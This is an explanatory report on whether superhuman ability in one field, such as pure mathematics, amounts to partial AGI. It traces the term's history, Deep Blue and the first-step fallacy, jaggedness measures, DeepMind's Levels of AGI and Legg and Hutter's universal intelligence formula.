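# Whether Superhuman Performance in One Field, Such as Pure Mathematics, Counts as Partial Artificial General Intelligence

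## What AGI, narrow AI and "partial AGI" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's and at least as good. People have disagreed about the exact standard for as long as the term has existed, and the uneven abilities of 2026's AI systems make that disagreement hard to ignore. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans in virtually all fields, had arrived. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, in a post reprinted in NDTV's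 *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

AI systems now help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they fail at some tasks a child can do. Is such a system an AGI, part of one, or neither?

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off arms races, and he used the phrase for machines that could run the factories and plan the battles without people. *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines it as AI that rivals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that is "usable in essentially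 any phase of industrial or military operations" in place of a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or have skills the job didn't require, and Gubrud expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic". A machine with a strange mix of strengths could therefore meet his standard if it could replace people in that work.

The phrase spread from a separate coinage around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. The obvious rival was "strong AI",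 which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting it. Its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

A workshop followed in 2006, and a yearly conference began in 2008. Goertzel says the workshop brought out AI researchers who had been hiding their interest in the subject to protect their reputations.

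Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI" in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that launched the term AGI. Narrow AI, which made up most of the field, meant programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. (Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from Kurzweil.) The chapter's examples of such areas are chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebraic calculation and mathematical theorem-proving. Because the chapter classed theorem-proving as narrow AI, it is harder to argue now that a theorem-proving machine is a partial AGI.

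The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees the term AGI as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue by researchers who felt that their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as an insult to everyone else in the field. Both give these views in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, where Bryson adds that many of the supposedly frivolous narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

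### Narrow systems and narrow excellence

Pennachin and Goertzel had in mind programs that did one thing. A chess engine is narrow in this sense because its developers built it for one kind of task and users can't give it any other. A chatbot that is superb at mathematics is a general-purpose model, which accepts almost any task in words, however well or badly it does each one. If asked to plan a wedding, the chatbot will produce a plan, possibly a bad one, whereas the chess engine can't accept the request. The chatbot therefore has a low score for wedding planning and the engine has none, which matters here because a low score can rise with the next version of the same model.

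Claude belongs with the chatbots. The theorem-proving of November 2026 is the same task as the theorem-proving on the 2007 list, but a very different kind of machine did it.

Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as two separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and tells Musser that AGI arrived with language. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge of the world, so in his view a machine that masters this task can go on to an unlimited range of others. People with brain damage can lose their language and still play chess or do mathematics, but he says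 there is no clean separation between language and such abilities in language models.

That argument shows that a model is broad, but not how capable it is. Gubrud's machines had to be usable wherever a human mind would otherwise be needed, and a barely articulate model is usable in few such places. In 2010 Goertzel published a formal definition of an intelligence's generality as distinct from its degree. He also grants that no real system will ever be totally general. If AGI means abilities as broad as a person's and at least as good, a model that accepts every task meets at most the breadth requirement.

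### The jagged profile

An ability profile is a list of how well one system does in each of many fields. Everyone's profile is uneven, but current AI models have far larger gaps between their strong and weak fields than people do, and their profiles are usually called "jagged". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post on 25 July 2024, giving the example of models that solve complex mathematical problems but make mistakes about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later, the management scholar Ethan Mollick pointed out that he and his co-authors had written about a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it (O'Toole, 2026, in *Phrase*).

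The Indian Express gives a more everyday example. In the summer of 2025, AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

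Karpathy himself warns in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that many of the silly mistakes people share come from free, outdated versions, while other people are using the newest models with good software around them. A profile is meaningful only if all its scores come from the same system. LeCun's comparison doesn't meet this condition, because the robots that cannot match an eight-year-old are a different system from Claude. His point counts against Musk's claim about the state of AI as a whole, but it is little evidence about the profile of any one model.

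Jaggedness surprises people because human abilities tend to go together. Karpathy describes them as highly correlated and as improving together from birth to adulthood. Psychologists have found for a century that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many credit a common factor, called *g*. Others dispute this interpretation. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that the tests behind it capture the values and circumstances of their time. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. She thinks, for example, that young children's fast learning is connected to their poor planning. Still, the correlation is reliable enough in daily life that people can safely assume someone who proves hard theorems also knows that a car has to be at the garage to be repaired there, though they can't yet assume the same about a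 machine.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a jaggedness index in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result, z = (x − μ) / σ, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They cap z in both directions, for instance at 3 and −3. The index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all the tasks, so a model scores zero if it is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task. Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests: the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require finding the rule behind patterns of coloured squares.

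| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues offer the figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few for a real profile. The two columns also use different human comparison groups. The mathematics column compares the models with people who took the AIME, whom they count as experts, while the visual column does not use such a select group. If the mathematics column compared the models with ordinary adults, most of whom would solve few or no AIME problems, the mathematical peak would be much higher and the profile more jagged.

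### Four meanings of "partial AGI"

Suppose a general-purpose model is far better at pure mathematics than at anything else. Someone who calls it a partial AGI could mean any of four things. This division is the report's own, and later sections use the same names.

- A component: one of the abilities that a general intelligence requires is in place. If AGI takes mathematics, memory, vision and several more, as a test that researchers applied to GPT-4 and GPT-5 assumes with its list of ten abilities, then a superb mathematician has one item on the list.
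- A degree: the system sits at some point on a scale that runs up to full AGI. Google DeepMind researchers proposed such a scale in 2023 and placed ChatGPT on it as "emerging AGI".
- A step: the system helps people, or other systems, to build the rest. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote after the Riemann proof that the models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, in a post that Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes.
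- A sign: the achievement is evidence of a general capacity that other fields have yet to draw on. In the same post Wang says that in other areas the models lacked know-how and context, and that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The component claim is the easiest to satisfy, since even a pocket calculator would count as a component for arithmetic, and it leaves open whether anyone can join the parts together. Calling the system a step is a claim about causes, and a thoroughly narrow system can satisfy it. Bryson's example is game-playing programs, which helped to bring about more capable machines without being general in any degree.

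Treating superhuman performance in one field as a sign of general intelligence is the boldest of the four readings and the easiest to get wrong. It assumes that *g*, the general factor linking people's performance across different mental tests, also applies to machines. The name AGI encourages this assumption, and Goertzel counted its echo of *g* among the name's strengths. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Weeraman's chatbots are a small piece of evidence for that view. Wang could answer that the chatbots lacked only context, though it is hard to say what more context the question needed.

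Whether the system has reached some degree of AGI depends on the scale, and so on the choices behind it.

### What a definition has to settle

Anyone who defines AGI has to say which tasks count. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes how definitions have since narrowed from any task a human can do, to any task a human can do at a computer, to most of the economically valuable computer tasks. (The article dates the term itself to the mid-twentieth century, but the ambition is decades older than the phrase.) Mitchell says definitions dropped physical tasks because robots kept struggling with physical objects. LeCun's example of the eight-year-old is a serious objection if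 Minsky's tasks count, but it is irrelevant under current definitions. This narrowing is part of why OpenAI could suggest in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra might be AGI while, as Musser notes, AGI would have arrived years earlier under some older definitions and would still not have arrived under others.

The definition also needs a human comparison group. Morris and colleagues name two main candidates, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. They use groups because no single person is good at everything. The expert standard is much higher, and a model can match the general adult sample in a field and still be of no use to a specialist.

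Definitions of AGI also differ on whether to judge what a system can do or how it learns. The DeepMind scale of 2023 measures performance and, by design, leaves out the process behind it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on AGI, include the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. On that view, a long list of skills is not enough, however good each of them is. François Chollet, who designs tests of this ability, says today's AI has "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. Chollet and Bach both care about skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to become good at a new task. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis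 would be evidence of performance, but no one could tell from the proof alone how much training the model had needed to produce it.

The last part of a definition is its aggregation rule, which turns a whole ability profile into one verdict. The rule might use the average, the weakest field, or a sum that weights each field by its economic value. Definitions often leave the rule unstated, though it can determine the verdict for a jagged system. Suppose that "human level" means a z-score of at least zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro passes on its average, 0.49, but fails on its weakest field, −1.02. Gemini 3 Pro passes under either rule, which mostly shows that two tasks are too few to base a definition on. Morris and colleagues use nearly the weakest-field rule, since they set a system's level of AGI by the floor of its general capability, even when it performs better in some fields.

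By the same figures, extraordinary mathematical ability may add little to an AI system's overall score. A perfect AIME paper, 15 out of 15, would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 2.50 in mathematics and 0.74 on average, and leave the score in its weakest field unchanged. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise these scores further, because the exam has no question that hard. On a harder exam, the mathematics score still could not exceed the cap of 3, which is about the level of the best person in a thousand.

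## Chess and the prediction that a champion program would be generally intelligent

Chess was the first full test of the idea that mastering one hard field is a sign of general intelligence. For decades, some researchers expected that a champion chess program would also be intelligent in many other areas, or at least that its builders would learn how intelligence works. In 1997, a computer that could only play chess beat the world champion.

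### What people predicted

Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, admitted in 1949 that computer chess was "of no practical importance", but he hoped it would help researchers tackle more significant problems, according to Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

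Newell (1983) later stated a premise that would justify such hopes. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, he listed functions that an intelligent system needs, including representing problems, recognising things and acquiring knowledge, and held that any intellectual endeavour of sufficient scope requires all of them. On this view, if chess has enough scope, a champion program must have the functions needed for many other tasks.

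The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the boldest version of the prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a list of ten speculations that he labelled as personal opinions. He expected that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could beat everyone would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and one might turn down a game and say, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis remembers finding this far-fetched even in 1979.

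Garry Kasparov, the world champion, agreed with Hofstadter about what a win would mean. In 1989, after defeating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He thought that was impossible, so he concluded that no computer would beat the champion. Hofstadter thought a machine might beat the champion, but only if it could do the other things too. Newell, Shaw and Simon had claimed that the builders of a successful program would have learned what thinking consists of. All of them would be wrong if a program became champion without having broader abilities or teaching its builders much about thinking.

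### How Deep Blue won

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. It chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, a method Shannon had set out in 1950. The machine generates its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. Where it stops, an evaluation function e gives the position p a number, which is high if the position is good for the machine. The machine then works backwards to find a value V for every earlier position:

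- V(p) = e(p), if the search stops at p;
- V(p) = the highest V among the positions one move later, if it is the machine's turn;
- V(p) = the lowest V among the positions one move later, if it is the opponent's turn.

Suppose move A allows two replies, worth +3 and −5 to the machine, and move B allows two replies, worth 0 and +1. The opponent would choose the reply worth less to the machine, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. If it has already examined B, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −5, without examining the other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, saves a great deal of work without making the choice worse.

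*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's builders, describes its evaluation function as essentially a sum of values. The hardware recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board and assigned each a value. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. Others combined several facts, such as whether an enemy pawn stood in front of a rook and whether enemy pieces guarded the squares at the far end of the rook's file. After losing the 1996 match, the team added patterns to fix weaknesses seen in those games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They spent most of the time between the two matches on the evaluation function because they thought the search was already good enough.

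Deep Blue used 30 ordinary processors to direct 480 specially designed chess chips, each of which could search at least two million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues report that the whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the match's longer searches and came near the usually quoted 200 million only in quiet positions. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two positions a second. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines much further.

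Almost none of this could serve another task. Each chip contained an eight-by-eight array of circuits that worked out legal chess moves, and the 8,000 patterns were about rooks, pawns and kings. Searching a tree of moves can be used in other games, but each game needs its own evaluation function, and the method works poorly when there are too many moves to consider. A chess position has about 40 legal moves, while a position in the board game Go has up to 361. The method is even harder to apply to a task like planning a wedding, which has no list of legal moves and no agreed way to score the result.

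Hoekenga points out that Deep Blue was a starting point for new supercomputing projects and for work on other games. So the engineers could reuse their experience, even though the machine's skill wasn't reusable. This gives some support for calling Deep Blue a step towards more capable machines, but none for calling its victory a sign of general intelligence.

### What Hofstadter and McCarthy concluded

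Hofstadter's prediction had failed, and years later he told an interviewer that the victory did not interest him. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. In his view, the win did not explain how people play chess or how Kasparov sees a chessboard. He wanted AI to explain human thought, and he regarded programs that did not try to, even impressive ones, as a diversion. If he is right, Newell, Shaw and Simon were also wrong, since IBM's team had built a successful chess machine without getting any closer to the core of human thinking.

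John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the field had wasted an opportunity with chess. Researchers often called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. McCarthy wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had focused their efforts from 1910 onwards on breeding flies to race. They would have learned some science, but mostly they would have had "very fast fruit flies".

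McCarthy complained that chess programmers had neglected particular mechanisms of human thought. Human players discard most moves without examining them. They also divide the board into regions, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each one separately before considering how they interact. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Programmers gave up on such ideas when they found that faster computers won more games. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thought that people would play almost as well as before, because they divide up every kind of problem, but that existing types of program could no longer search deeply enough.

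The wide board shows why the same skill can be a sign of general intelligence in a person but not in a machine. If McCarthy is right, people play chess with abilities they also use elsewhere, so a strong player probably has abilities that are useful outside chess. Deep Blue reached the same strength with machinery that was useful only for chess. The contrast is less stark than McCarthy makes it, because Deep Blue's search was highly selective and, as he acknowledged in a footnote, did some discarding too, although that selectivity would have helped the machine only with chess.

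### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake behind many such predictions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, described it as the belief that every program since the first has moved researchers along "a continuum at the end of which is AI", so even a trivial advance counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is closer to the moon, but climbing will not take it much further. The columnist Charles Krauthammer used a similar image, "We have just seen the ape straighten his back", to present Deep Blue's win as real progress.

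In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists this mistake as the first of four common fallacies about AI, and describes it as the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are people who described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle researchers keep failing to foresee is common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that humans use without noticing.

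The argument shows only that a machine's success in a narrow field does not establish how much closer anyone is to AGI. Work in that field may still contribute to AGI. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, considered Deep Blue an incremental step towards a machine with broad intelligence. He could have been right, but he would need to show which later advances depended on it. Mitchell credits the major advances of the 2010s to deep neural networks, which learn from data, whereas IBM's team had programmed most of Deep Blue's chess patterns by hand. On that evidence, Deep Blue was at most a small step towards broad intelligence.

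GPT-3 is a harder case for Mitchell. It was already a general-purpose model, and its successors have become much better at many kinds of task. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that in 2025 GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. People who called GPT-3 a step towards broader abilities were right about that, whether or not the path leads to AGI.

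The fallacy therefore applies to a general-purpose model in a weaker form. Anyone can test the model's other abilities instead of guessing at them from its mathematics. A high mathematics score still does not guarantee high scores on other tests, as the chatbots that advised walking to the repair shop showed. Mitchell has since argued that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and that researchers should study it with methods adapted from work on babies and animals (Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026)).

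### The AI effect and moving goalposts

Many people in AI have the opposite complaint, that whenever a machine acquires a skill that seemed to require intelligence, everyone else decides the skill never required it. This is known as the AI effect, or moving the goalposts. Scientific American describes how chess, long a stand-in for thinking, suddenly mattered less to discussions of intelligence after 1997, and how GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. Hofstadter himself has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" in this way to preserve humanity's distinction.

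The complaint is fair against some criticism of Deep Blue. Many critics denied that it was intelligent at all because it searched "blindly" through millions of positions. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replies that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into small operations that are not themselves intelligent. The operations of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind, and so would those of a brain's neurons. He also asks how anyone knows what grandmasters' brains do, since people are unaware of most of their own mental processing. If critics stop calling a machine intelligent as soon as they can see how it works, no machine could meet their standard.

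McDermott himself denied that Deep Blue was truly intelligent because its abilities were too narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won, so he called it only a "little bit" intelligent. This objection still applies even when we fully understand how the machine works, but a machine with broader abilities could overcome it.

Dropping chess as a criterion was also a reasonable response to evidence. How strongly a win over the world champion suggests that a program is general rather than narrow depends on the ratio P(win | general) / P(win | narrow). Hofstadter and Kasparov thought that a narrow program had almost no chance of winning. If, to use invented numbers, a general program has a 1 in 2 chance and a narrow one has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a win multiplies the odds that the program is general by 500. But Deep Blue was certainly narrow, and it won. Kasparov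 has noted that a smartphone chess app can now be stronger than Deep Blue. If a well-made narrow program's chance is now close to 1 and a general program's is still 1 in 2, the ratio falls to about 0.5, and a win becomes slight evidence that the program is narrow.

McCarthy (1989) had complained before Kasparov's defeat that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science, and that the program Deep Thought had needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat. He therefore did not invent his 1997 verdict as an excuse after the match. Dreyfus's record is harder to judge. Many researchers took his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* as a prediction that computers would never play good chess, but he told Hoekenga that he had only been listing what they could not do at the time.

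Davis comes closer to evasion. Writing after Kasparov's victory in 1996, he granted that Hofstadter's prediction had failed but argued that the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped outside the game to find the machine's weaknesses. He added that the essential point would hold even if a later program overcame this ability. A year later Kasparov again tried to exploit the computer's weaknesses. He won the first game but lost the second after Deep Blue ignored a pawn he had offered as bait. Davis cannot treat the earlier victory as proof of his view if this defeat does not count against it. He may well be right that a reasoner who can think abstractly has far wider abilities than one who cannot, but he needs evidence from outside chess.

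Observers knew that Deep Blue was narrow because they knew how IBM had built it, but the design of a general-purpose model does not settle whether its mathematical skill is narrow in the same way. A critic who dismisses the model's theorems as the product of a narrow skill, like Deep Blue's chess, has to show from its work in other fields that its ability is limited to mathematics.

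## AlphaZero and AlphaFold under formal measures of generality

People disagree about whether today's general-purpose models are general enough to count as AGI, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure generality. AlphaZero and AlphaFold, both from Google DeepMind, are useful for testing these measures. Each is better than any human at what it does and can do nothing else, so a sensible measure of generality should give both a low score.

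AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Unlike Deep Blue, it started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. It searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate how promising each position is and which moves are worth examining. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess version can't play Go.

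AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that form its chain. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and biologists had relied on slow laboratory experiments to find it. AlphaFold can't play any game, AlphaZero can't analyze proteins, and neither system accepts requests in words.

### The Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort AI systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). ChatGPT counted as an "emerging AGI" on this DeepMind scale, whose table of examples dates from 2023.

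| Level | Human standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
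| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of people | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | none yet; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so AlphaZero is compared with people who play the game. For AlphaFold, Morris and colleagues use the world's top scientists as the comparison group and judge that it predicts protein structures better than those scientists do. Neither rating shows how far ahead of people the system is, because Level 5 has no upper limit. A program that barely beats the best human gets the same rating as one that no human could come close to beating.

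Both systems are at the top of the narrow column, so making AlphaFold ten times more accurate would not change its place. To move to the general column, it would have to perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaZero learned to play its games, but they were all board games whose rules its developers had supplied.

A general system must perform at a given level on most tasks to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people who are generally intelligent also have weak spots. Suppose there are 20 tasks and the required share is 90%, a figure they mention only as an example. A model that is superhuman at mathematics, Competent at 17 other tasks and Emerging at the last two is a Competent AGI. It would have the same rating if its mathematics were only Competent. It would drop to Emerging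 AGI if one more task slipped to Emerging, even if its mathematics stayed superhuman.

Morris and colleagues put the language models of 2023 in both the general and narrow columns. They rated the models Emerging AGI overall, but Competent Narrow AI for short essays and simple coding. They recommend that each model's documentation report such a mixture. A chatbot that surpassed every mathematician could likewise be superhuman in the narrow column for mathematics, while its general level depended on its performance on other tasks. It would be a partial AGI in the sense that it had reached some degree of generality, with mathematics as one of the many tasks that counted toward that level.

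Several rival definitions of AGI fit on the scale at different levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI at Emerging, and OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work at Exceptional. Many of the older definitions most closely match Competent AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore have different levels in mind.

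Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count toward the scale or what share of them a system must pass, and they propose no test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute, gives the scale only partial marks for testability for this reason, but high marks for making generality explicit. Google researchers have since treated the scale as a first step and, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposed a list of human cognitive abilities that a test should cover. These gaps do not affect AlphaZero or AlphaFold, which would fail any plausible list of tasks, but they matter a great deal for a model that passes most tasks and fails some.

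### Why two columns may be too few

The table has five levels of performance above "No AI" but only two levels of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality is not binary, and they grade AI agents on five levels by the range of tasks they can handle. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) list the fourth of these levels as "majority task domain mastery".

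The criticism applies better to the table than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but then divide it into a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and a "wide range" without fixing the point where one becomes the other. A program that plays three games is clearly on the narrow side, but a hypothetical system that could do all of pure mathematics, physics and programming, and nothing else, would be hard to place. With more steps on the scale, evaluators could rate such a system higher as it gained fields, without having to decide whether it was general.

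More steps would not help AlphaFold, which has one task and would stay near the bottom of any scale based on breadth.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column for "specialized generalists" between the narrow and general columns. The new column's first stage is in the Expert row, and its examples are language models adapted for medicine. The paper presents specialized generalists as a path from Emerging AGI to Expert AGI. A chatbot with outstanding mathematics fits this column better than the narrow or general column. This placement doesn't show that the chatbot is on a path to AGI, because it is no evidence that expertise in one field will spread to others.

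### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and helped develop the Levels, had proposed a very different measure sixteen years earlier. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses definitions of human intelligence from psychology into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then expresses it mathematically.

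In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it wins a dollar if it is right. An environment can also be a game of chess or an exam, as long as a computer could simulate it. The agent's score is

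Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The letter μ stands for one of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
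- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter base their choice of weights on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. People who answer 10 are choosing the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that tend to do the same. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

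Legg and Hutter apply the measure to Deep Blue. Deep Blue's expected reward in the chess environment is very high, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little in other environments, so its total score is very low. They compare it with a crude learning program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table. Nine times out of ten, this program takes the action that has worked best so far; otherwise it acts at random. It would be very bad at chess, but Legg and Hutter rank it above Deep Blue because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment. By the same reasoning, it would also rank above AlphaFold, which cannot attempt a task such as guessing coin tosses.

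AlphaZero is a slightly harder case, because the name refers to both a trained chess player and the procedure that produced it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that the ideal agent in this theory is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with an AI system's design and training method rather than the finished model. AlphaZero's training method can master several games and would score higher than any single network it has produced. But it needs the rules in advance, whereas Legg and Hutter's agents have to work out each environment from observations and rewards alone.

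### A worked example with three environments

Suppose that the world contained only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Reward at 3 bits | Reward at 5 bits | Reward at 10 bits | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.079 |
| Specialist in the 10-bit environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
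| Specialist in the 5-bit environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Specialist in the 3-bit environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The generalist easily outscores the agent that specialises in the most complex environment, which is the result Legg and Hutter wanted for Deep Blue. But because the simplest environment, at 3 bits, carries about 80% of the total weight, an agent that masters only that one outscores a generalist that is half-good at everything. The generalist would have to raise its reward to about 0.8 in all three environments to overtake it. The formula therefore gives low scores to specialists in complex environments, including AlphaZero and AlphaFold, but doesn't reward breadth as such.

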